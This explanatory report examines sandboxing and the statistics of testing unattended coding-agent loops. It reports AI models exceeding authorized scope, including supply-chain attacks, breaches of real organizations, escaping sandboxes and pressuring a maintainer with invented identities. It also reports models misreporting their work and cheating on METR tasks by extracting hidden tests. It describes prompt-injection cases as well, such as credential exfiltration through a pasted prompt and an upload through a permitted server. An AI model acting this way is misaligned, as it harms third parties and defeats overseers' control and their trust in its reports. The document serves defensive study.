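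In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published simulations in which it gave models a security test and measured how often they attacked software outside the test's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI reworded the instructions to explicitly restrict the test to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

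Astra often asked for permission before acting. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The operator of an unattended loop has to decide what the agent receives when it asks a question and nobody is there. The software should refuse the action and let the agent do something else, rather than send an encouraging stock reply.

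AISI drew on earlier incidents to design the tests and switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, so the 29.2% isn't an estimate for ordinary coding work. Astra may also have detected that the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result. Differences in skill could explain some of the gap between models, since a weaker model might attempt an attack and fail to complete it.

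OpenAI's tests ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. According to OpenAI figures in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results could be correct for their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. An operator who saw only the 0% could easily have concluded that Astra would stay within its instructions, which AISI's result contradicts.

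On 28 September, the day AISI published its simulations, OpenAI said it had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

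Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the same model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An overnight loop needs that persistence, since an agent that stops at the first error won't finish its task. But if the agent has a credential it isn't supposed to use, it may treat that restriction as another obstacle to get past.

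OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. Cutting off access limits what the models can do whether or not they follow instructions. This restriction may still be needed, because the GPT-6.2 system card, discussed in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. The new models were also more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

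People can also be wrong about the permitted scope. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Help Net Security, a misconfiguration had left a third-party test environment connected to the open internet. AISI had a similar incident in an exercise it describes as 122 runs of seven models, but the internet access was deliberate. Willison was surprised that AISI had used no network sandbox, but not that agents with their cyber classifiers switched off had attacked real targets.

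A misconfiguration like Anthropic's is fairly easy to check for. Before the agent first runs unattended overnight, the team can run an ordinary script inside its environment that tries to open an outside address, read a dummy password and write to a protected file. If any of these attempts succeeds, the permitted scope is larger than the team thought.

### How to build a boundary

Anthropic isolates each of three products differently. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers that lasts for one session. A container usually shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with other programs on the machine. Anthropic adds gVisor, an established tool that strengthens the separation between the container and the rest of the machine. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, where a lighter sandbox built into the operating system restricts its commands.

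Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A virtual machine takes longer to start, but the code can access only the folders that the user shares with it. Anthropic chose this stronger boundary because it doesn't expect office workers to judge shell commands. An unattended loop also has nobody present to judge them.

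The isolated environment then needs rules for the network, credentials and files. The safest network rule is to block all connections except those on an approved list. Credentials should stay outside the environment, because an agent can't leak a password it never receives. Cowork keeps the user's passwords in the host computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a limited token for each session, which an administrator can revoke separately.

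Cowork can share a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without deletion. The no-delete setting would stop a careless clean-up command, but it presumably wouldn't stop an agent from overwriting a document with an empty one. Important files therefore still need a backup elsewhere.

Some agents need a credential that can spend money or change real systems. When Willison wanted Claude Code to measure how quickly an application started on a hosting service, he created a separate organization there with a $5 budget and gave the agent a key that worked only in that organization. The experiment therefore couldn't affect his other applications or cost him much.

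Most approvals become unnecessary once a boundary is in place. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside its workspace without asking, which cut permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic also publishes a reference development container for Claude Code, which it says exists "precisely so that the agent can run unattended". The drop in prompts suggests that agents can do most of their work inside a fairly tight boundary, but it doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented.

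For the nightly loop, a reasonable boundary would be a new container each evening with a fresh copy of the repository. The agent could contact one package server and the company's code host, using a credential that can push only to its own branches and open pull requests. The gate's settings and the existing tests would be read-only. At 6 a.m., ordinary software would delete the container. The agent could still waste the night, damage its own branches or leak source code through one of the two permitted servers, but it couldn't reach the production database.

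The boundary should also have no exceptions that the agent can trigger. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and Anthropic says a persuasive planted prompt or a tired user can get a command past that process. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent loop out because Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. It kept code execution inside and says the move had minimal effect on security.

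Teams can't assume that a coding agent comes with a boundary like this. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven agents. The simplest had only cost and step limits for safety, while OpenAI's Codex combined policy rules, a model reviewer and an operating-system sandbox. Willison (2026) complains that sandboxing products rarely have thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He welcomes Anthropic's account as an exception.

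### A malicious request from a trusted user

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested what happens when an attacker deceives the user instead of the agent. The researcher sent an employee an email that looked like a colleague's request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt described routine setup, but it also asked Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. In 25 tries, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

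All 25 tries used the same prompt, so the 96% can't be generalised to other deceptive requests. But the exercise exposes a weakness in any defence that relies on what the user wants. The classifier in auto mode, for example, compares each action with the user's messages, and here the user's message contained the request. Requiring approval for each action might not have helped either, because the approver would have been the employee who had just pasted in the instructions.

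Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft. If the credentials had been outside the sandbox, Claude would have had nothing to send, and if the network had blocked unknown addresses, it would have had nowhere to send them. Neither protection depends on anyone recognizing the attack. (Auto mode's current rule against sending private data out might catch this prompt today, but the classifier would still have to recognize the data as private.)

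An unattended loop could repeat this mistake every night, because its operator writes the instructions once and may not read them again. Malicious instructions can also spread after someone has discovered them. When the researchers shared the prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The researchers added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

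### Where boundaries fail

Cowork can't work without access to Anthropic's own servers, so its network rules permit them. An outside researcher found that a malicious file in a user's folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers were a permitted destination. Anthropic concluded that permitting a destination permits every function available there. It fixed this case with a filter that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

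The nightly loop has this problem with its code host. If the host also serves the public, an agent that can reach the company's repository can probably reach a stranger's. Limiting the agent's own credential doesn't help if text planted by an attacker supplies a different one. The operator needs a filter that checks which account each request uses, or a host that outsiders can't use.

Anthropic also found that the parts it had built itself were the weakest. Its virtual machines and standard isolation tools held up, but its own network filter failed in the Cowork case. Claude Code also read a downloaded project's settings too early, and outside researchers reported three ways the project could use this to run code before the user had agreed to trust its folder. One company's record can't establish a general rule, but there is a convincing explanation, which is that skilled attackers have been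 testing the standard tools for years. A team that builds its own filter should expect that part to need the most scrutiny.

Isolation can also hide an agent's activity from a company's security team. Many firms install software on each computer to detect suspicious activity, but it can't see inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. A team that isolates its loop therefore has to save the records outside the container before the container is deleted.

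More capable models are also better at finding ways around a boundary. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, apparently trying to be helpful. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes attack tests on a simulated company network that AISI had hardened. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models had some advantages, including a misconfiguration that gave them more access than AISI intended and the absence of human defenders. An office network also differs from an agent's sandbox. Still, a boundary that held against one model could fail against its replacement, so teams should retest their boundaries whenever they change models.

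### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should stop well short of full autonomy because the risks to people grow as users give up more control to an agent. An error early in a long task can cause further errors with nobody to catch them. A hijacked agent can leak private information, which an attacker can use against the user and other people. People may also trust the agent more than it deserves. The most serious concern is that an agent with complete freedom to write and run code could override human control.

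The researchers prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Nobody approves the nightly loop's actions, but it is not fully autonomous by that definition because people decided in advance which files and servers it could reach. A supporter of unattended loops can accept the argument against full autonomy and reply that people still control the loop by setting its limits.

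That reply doesn't settle the matter, because the paper also classifies agents by what the model does. Its highest level, "fully autonomous agent", covers any model that creates and executes new code, and the paper lists the system as in control at that level. Almost every coding agent would qualify, including one in a disposable container with no network. This seems too broad if the concern is harm to people, since the agent in that container can do very little harm. The definition based on constraints is the more useful guide to risk.

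Their concern matters more when the constraints are weak. The paper's first three authors all worked at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026, about 17 months after the paper appeared, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and breached Hugging Face's systems, although people had set constraints for those agents too. AISI expects sandboxing and monitoring to remain useful but warns that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

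Constraints can also loosen gradually for commercial reasons. Anthropic says it gives its agents more access because, as they become able to do more work, it loses more by not deploying them. That may be right in each case, but a company that follows this reasoning every year will keep increasing the damage its agents could do, and it will have to keep improving the boundary around them just to hold the risk steady.

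A self-improvement loop can meet the paper's definition of full autonomy even inside a container. If the agent can edit its own permissions, its test tasks or the program that decides whether to keep an edit, its constraints are no longer predefined. To prevent this, the operator would have to store all three where the agent can't write and have a person approve any change to them.

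## What a bench result says about the failure rate

A mediocre gate is tolerable when the boundary is tight, but some loops need a credential that works on real systems. The operator of such a loop has to know how often the gate will let a dangerous action through, and may have only a bench result, which is a score on a fixed set of test tasks. Even if the score is perfect, the failure rate could still be high enough to cause regular accidents in a loop that runs every night.

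### No failures in n trials

If a gate misses an unknown share p of dangerous actions and the trials are independent, it stops all n dangerous actions in a test with probability (1 − p)^n. A gate that misses 1% has a 37% chance of stopping all 100 dangerous actions in a test, so stopping all 100 is poor evidence that a gate misses fewer than 1%.

Statisticians usually rule out a value of p if it would have produced the clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

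p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This value of p is the 95% upper limit. The true rate may be far lower, but the test alone can't show that.

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

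The tester should choose the number of trials in advance. Suppose the tester plans 299 trials, sees one failure, and continues to 473 in the hope of seeing no more. A gate that misses exactly 1% then has two chances to pass, and it passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

A lower confidence level requires fewer test episodes. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates systems trained by reinforcement learning, uses the same formula at 90% confidence, where about 45 clean episodes are enough to support a failure rate below 5%.

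A reported failure rate of 0% means little without the number of trials. Zero failures in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate of 14%, while zero in 2,000 are compatible with 0.15%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined near-zero results in AI developers' reports and found that the denominators were counts of different things. One OpenAI figure used repeated runs of a single task, while one from Anthropic used tasks on which the model had up to 30 tries. Neither denominator can be used as the number of trials in these calculations, because neither is a count of independent trials.

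### 720 attempts at 72 attacks

Trajectory Labs' prompt-injection test of auto mode is an example of a clean result. According to Anthropic, the test used 72 scenarios that the company had no access to beforehand. An attack counted as successful if it led the agent to take an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. The testers optimized the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, then ran each scenario ten times against newer models.

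The test used the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were public on 17 July 2026, both with the same simple browser tools, so it didn't cover the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning setting and the Claude models at "high".

In auto mode, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 each faced 720 attempts, and none succeeded. If the attempts are independent, the upper limit on each model's failure rate is 0.42%. If all ten attempts at a scenario always end the same way, the test has only 72 independent trials per model and the limit is 4.1%.

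The limit depends so much on the repeats because a second run of the same attack may add almost no information. A model that detects a fake invoice once will probably detect it all ten times, and those ten results are no evidence about whether it would detect a poisoned calendar entry. Statisticians call such results clustered. Repeats are still useful because an attack that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But 720 different scenarios, run once each, would have supported the 0.42% limit without any assumption about repeats.

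Most real cases lie between the two extremes. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a standard survey research formula for the design effect, 1 + ρ(k − 1), where k is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same scenario. Dividing 720 by the design effect gives roughly the equivalent number of independent trials.

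| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent trials | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

A clean result can't show which row applies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust for correlation by comparing how far results from the same cluster depart from the average. But when all 720 results are identical, none departs from the average, so the formula gives a margin of error of zero. Resampling whole clusters, as the Python library *evalci* (2026) does, has the same problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns more generally against normal-approximation error bars on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

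Benchmarks on which some attacks succeed suggest how strong the correlation might be. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers got past that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The correlation makes little difference over ten attempts but a large one over a hundred, presumably because some defences hold however often the attacker tries. If Trajectory Labs' repeats were similarly correlated, the true limit would be closer to 0.4% than to 4%. The repeats may be more strongly correlated, though, if each used exactly the same attack.

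A clean result in one test also doesn't rule out failures in another. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) cites a benchmark on which single attacks against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. At that rate, there is about a 24% chance that none of 720 independent attacks would succeed.

The clean result is even weaker evidence about auto mode itself. The 0.09% average success rate with all checks bypassed would be two successes in 2,160 attempts across the three models. If auto mode had made no difference, there would still have been about a 14% chance that all 2,160 attempts failed.

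Clustering also affects the comparison with Codex. The 5.83% success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol is 42 of 720 attempts. The 95% interval is about 4% to 8% if the attempts were independent, but about 2% to 14% if they were fully clustered. Each scenario had only ten attempts, so the 42 successes came from at least five scenarios. If they came from exactly five, and Claude resisted all five, equally good products would produce a split that one-sided by chance about 6% of the time. A count of the scenarios with at least one success would show how close the test came to this extreme.

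More test attempts don't always give a better estimate of the failure rate against determined attackers, because those attackers are not a random sample. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 injection attempts failed. The formula would give an upper limit of 0.05%, but only for attempts by people like those who took part. Willison still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed.

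### Nine misses in 52

In Anthropic's March test, auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions, or about nine of 52. The 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%, using Wilson's method, which works better on small samples than adding and subtracting a standard error. The interval just includes 9.7%, the miss rate OpenAI measured for its own gate on synthetic overeager actions. These two figures therefore don't show that OpenAI's gate is better, even setting aside the differences between the tests.

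The interval covers only the luck of the draw, not any bias from leaving out overreach that nobody noticed.

Anthropic knows how often its gate blocks harmless actions much more precisely than how often it misses dangerous ones. It measured the rate of false blocks at 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls, or about 40 blocks, which gives an interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. Harmless actions are plentiful, but to collect dangerous ones Anthropic had to wait until Claude attempted something dangerous in a real session and someone captured and labelled it. Narrowing the 17% to within three percentage points either way would take about 600 such cases. A vendor can therefore have good data for reducing false blocks while knowing rather little about how often its gate lets dangerous actions through.

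### From a miss rate to a number of accidents

A miss rate applies only to dangerous actions, so the number of accidents also depends on how many dangerous actions reach the gate. Let N be the number of gated actions, b the share of them that are dangerous, and m the miss rate. The expected number of misses is N·b·m. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − (1 − bm)^N.

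The earlier examples used a b of one dangerous action in 1,000. If b is instead 1 in 10,000, the nightly loop, with 1,000 gated actions a night and a miss rate of 17%, would average 0.017 misses a night, or about six a year. The chance of at least one miss in the first 30 nights would be 40%.

| Dangerous share b | Misses a year (m = 17%) | Range for m from 9% to 30% | Chance of a miss within 30 nights (m = 17%) |
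|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 62 | 33 to 110 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.2 | 3.3 to 11 | 40% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 to 1.1 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.11 | 0.5% |

The uncertainty in m changes the yearly figure by a factor of about three, whereas b could plausibly take any value in the table. Tests of a gate don't measure b, because the people who build the tests choose how many dangerous cases to include. All 52 actions in Anthropic's set were dangerous, for example. In real use, b depends on the model, the task, the instructions and the tools, so a figure from another company's loop may be far off.

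Counting the gate's blocks doesn't give b either. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll software company Gusto include at least one blocked action, and takes this as evidence that the gate is useful. It may well be, but with a false-block rate of 0.4%, false blocks alone would produce that figure if a typical session sent 26 harmless actions to the gate.

A team can estimate b by examining its own loop's actions. The nightly loop produces 30,000 gated actions in 30 nights, almost exactly the number needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 if none turns out to be dangerous. Instead of reading all 30,000 commands, the team could use a very strict classifier to pick out suspicious ones. The first stage of auto mode, used alone, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and caught about 93% of dangerous ones. A filter that did as well would leave about 2,550 actions to read, which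 would take 43 hours if the reader spent a minute looking up what each command affected.

Dangerous actions may also come in bursts, as when one poisoned web page affects a whole night's work. Bursts make accidents rarer and larger without changing the expected number of misses. With b at 1 in 10,000, the expected number is about 0.5 in 30 nights. If misses always came ten at a time, the chance of having any in that period would fall from 40% to 5%, so a month without a miss would be much weaker evidence that the loop is safe.

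### Six runs in 141,006

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems.

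Six breaches in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 23,500. At that rate, a suite of 1,000 runs would contain no such breach 96% of the time, since (1 − 6/141,006)^1,000 is 0.96. A tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The six runs are also clustered. Four came from the same exercise, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional company, found the real one online and attacked it. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. The evidence is closer to three events than six, and Anthropic counted three incidents.

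The number of failures found is a minimum, because a search of transcripts can miss some. Anthropic later reported that its search had overlooked a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case of similar severity.

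The average also doesn't show how likely a breach was in the situations that could prompt one. When Anthropic recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about how well the simulation reflects real behaviour, but the comparison suggests that the behaviour was common in a situation that rarely arose. Even at the 30% rate, ten runs of an exercise that recreated this situation would probably have revealed the problem, while thousands of runs of other exercises might not have. Anthropic says it had never tested an exercise with both mixed signals about whether the environment was real and no intended solution within the exercise's scope.

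*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that if harm is rare enough, a clean result from a fixed number of roughly independent trials can't be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. The theorem applies to whatever event the tester counts, so counting a more common event can help. For example, a team could count every attempt to contact an outside address instead of counting only break-ins. One model in Anthropic's review scanned about 9,000 internet targets before it compromised one, so a tester counting contact attempts would have had many more events to detect.

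A team can also estimate how likely the next test session is to contain a new kind of failure. If 12 kinds of failure each occurred exactly once in 3,000 sessions, that chance is about 12 in 3,000, or 0.4%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, and it works because kinds seen only once suggest that other rare kinds haven't appeared yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper limits for this probability that remain valid however often the tester checks them. It tests these limits on a population of 4,961 coding sessions, for which the true probability can be calculated. The method requires someone to sort every failure into a kind, and it applies only to new sessions drawn from the same population as the old ones.

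### A thousand steps in a row

An average success rate can be misleading for a long loop. If any error ruins the run, an agent that gets 99.9% of single steps right on a bench has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). To complete 95% of its 1,000-step runs, it could average no more than one error in about 19,500 steps.

This formula doesn't hold when the agent can recover from errors. If it notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 10,000 does lasting damage, and the chance of completing the run rises to 90%. For example, an agent can usually recover from a false block by retrying. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an overnight run of 1,000 gated actions has less than a 2% chance of avoiding one, so almost every run would fail if each false block ended it.

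An agent can recover from a failing test or a mistyped command because it gets an error message and can try again. Retrying doesn't undo an email to the wrong customer or the deletion of a database with no backup, and the agent won't try to fix a mistake it never notices. The chance of finishing a run without such an error still shrinks with every step. An operator should therefore measure irreversible errors separately, since an overall success rate combines them with errors that take a few seconds to fix.

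The formula also assumes that every step is equally risky and that errors don't cause further errors. Suppose the work is easy on half of the nights and produces no errors, while the other half have an error rate of 0.2% per step. The average success rate per step is still 99.9%, but 57% of the nights would finish without an error. An early mistake can also make later steps worse, as when an agent misreads the task and builds on its misreading for hours.

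Testing individual steps or stages is much faster than testing whole overnight runs, but the result for the whole run then depends on how the tester combines them. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops statistical limits for multi-step tasks and warns that they hold only under modelling assumptions that audits don't test. Testing whole runs avoids these assumptions, but each night counts as one trial, so ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 at 95% confidence would take 299 nights without a failure.

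### What testing alone can't show

Engineers ran into these limits decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In civil aviation, a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much testing would show that a program met such a requirement.

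If a system fails at a constant but unknown rate, and an observer knows only that it has run for a time T without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is T/(T + t). The chance that it will run for as long again without failing is therefore only 50%, however long T is.

For the nightly loop, 30 clean nights would give a 50% chance of 30 more and an 8% chance of a clean year. The operator would need 570 clean nights for a 95% chance of 30 more. These figures assume the operator starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, which is too pessimistic for most teams. If a team could justify counting 300 clean nights from a nearly identical loop, then 30 clean nights of its own would give a 92% chance of 30 more.

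Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

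A software agent is easier to run in large numbers than an aircraft computer, but its operator can soon run into the same difficulty. Suppose the nightly loop has production access, and its operator wants no more than a 1% chance per year that a dangerous action gets through. The loop sends 365,000 actions to the gate each year, so b × m must be below about 1 in 36 million. Showing that by testing would take 109 million clean actions, which the loop would need nearly 300 years to produce.

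A vendor with 10,000 customers running similar loops could collect that many actions in 11 nights. It would still have to check whether each action was harmless, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking whether an output is correct can take longer than producing it. The customers' loops would also differ in tools and tasks, so their combined record might not apply to any one of them.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem. In one dataset that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, testing a program for almost 12 times as long made its average time between failures less than four times longer. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining ones take longer to appear. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be another long period without failures. In a self-improvement loop, that period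 would start again each time the agent edited itself.

Littlewood and Strigini examined what other evidence could support a stronger claim. A good record with similar systems helps, but nobody had an accepted way to measure whether two programs were similar enough. Building two versions separately and comparing their outputs also helps, but less than it would if the versions failed independently, because some inputs are hard for both. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the system, which may not match the real system. Combining all this evidence justifies somewhat more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini didn't expect it to come close to supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

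*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

The more practical answer is to design the larger system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that never let engineers assume safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. The plant had to get the rest of its safety from separate mechanisms. NASA's *Design for Validation* applies the similar principle that a system's reliability shouldn't depend directly on quantities nobody can measure accurately.

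In the nightly loop, b is one of those quantities. The loop's safety depends heavily on b if the agent has production access, but much less if it can't reach the production password or servers.

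## Why a good bench result may not carry over to an unattended loop

A calculated upper limit on the failure rate, such as 0.42%, applies to the loop only if five assumptions hold: the loop does the same kinds of task as the test, it has the same tools and permissions, no attacker adapts to it, the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, and the team didn't use the test to choose the system. If any of these is false, running more trials gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate on the test, not in the loop.

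### A different mix of tasks

A bench score is an average over the tasks the testers chose, so it may not hold for a loop with a different mix of tasks. Suppose 90% of a bench's runs are library updates, where the agent does something harmful in 0.1% of runs, and 10% are clean-up jobs, where it does so in 5%. The overall rate is 0.59%. With the same agent and the same gate, a loop split evenly between the two kinds of run would have a rate of 2.55%, more than four times as high.

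If a tester reports failure rates by type of task, a team can estimate its own loop's failure rate by multiplying the rate for each type by that type's share of the loop's tasks and adding the results. The team needs to update the shares over time, because people who trust a loop with library updates tend to give it other jobs.

Reweighting can't account for a type of task that the bench left out. Auto mode missed 17% of dangerous actions in Anthropic's sample and 81% in AmPermBench, where the requests were deliberately ambiguous. Probably no reweighting of Anthropic's sample would have predicted the second figure.

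### A changed setting

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how security settings affect attack success by turning them on and off individually in six coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, that all used the same underlying model. The 23 coding tasks all contained misleading text or malicious files. Attacks succeeded 95.6% of the time with automatic approval on and 29.2% with it off. Isolating the network reduced attack success from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also reduced the agents' completion of legitimate work by 24.5 percentage points.

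Every task contained an attack, so the 95.6% isn't a failure rate for ordinary use. The agents also completed more legitimate work with automatic approval on, so some of the increase probably comes from their doing more overall. But a team that tests an agent with approval prompts on, then turns them off at night, has tested a different system from the one it runs overnight. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of a team that adds a credential or updates the model after the test.

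In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times under permissive conditions, with the agents connected to the live internet and their cyber classifiers switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

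Seventeen of the actions came from Claude Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, and two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. The instructions probably mattered too. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. But Mythos 5 also behaved this way in some runs with the right instructions.

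This suggests that behaviour depends heavily on the model and its conditions. AISI gives no matching results with the classifiers on or the internet closed, so it is unclear how much each condition contributed, and 10 in 122 can't be taken as an estimate for products with their safeguards on. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. This is mildly reassuring, but it reflects a lack of reports rather than a measured rate.

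The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. The formulas for n trials don't account for this. The same thing could happen among copies of a loop that share a code host.

### Attackers who keep trying

Trajectory Labs' 72 attack scenarios were fixed, so zero successes in 720 attempts measures how well the models resist those scenarios. A real attacker can test attacks on the current product, find out what the gate blocks, and change the attack.

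A bench result is an average over many attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. If each new variant had an independent 0.2% chance of success, an attacker who tried 1,000 variants would have an 86% chance of at least one success. They could then reuse that variant against every loop that reads the same kind of page, and it might work far more often than 0.2% of the time.

Apollo's retest of auto mode, on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, comes closer to this situation. But Apollo ran the same attacks against the old and new versions, so the retest doesn't show what Apollo would have found by probing the new version for another two weeks.

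Willison found the zero-success result encouraging but wanted more independent confirmation. He had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026 and said he would love to be wrong. Within three weeks of the announcement, he relayed a security researcher's report of a working attack (*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, 2026). Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the report rested on a handful of runs.

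One successful attack is enough to show that a benchmark result of zero successful attacks doesn't hold for attacks in general, although a handful of runs is too few to establish a success rate.

In a better test, the team would give skilled attackers the current version, let them see what it blocks, and record how many hours they need for their first success. The team could then compare that effort with what an attacker would gain. The result would go out of date as attackers learn, so the team would have to repeat the test.

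### Cheating and recognizing a test

In June, METR (2026) had trouble estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated so often. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent program.

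| How METR scores the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

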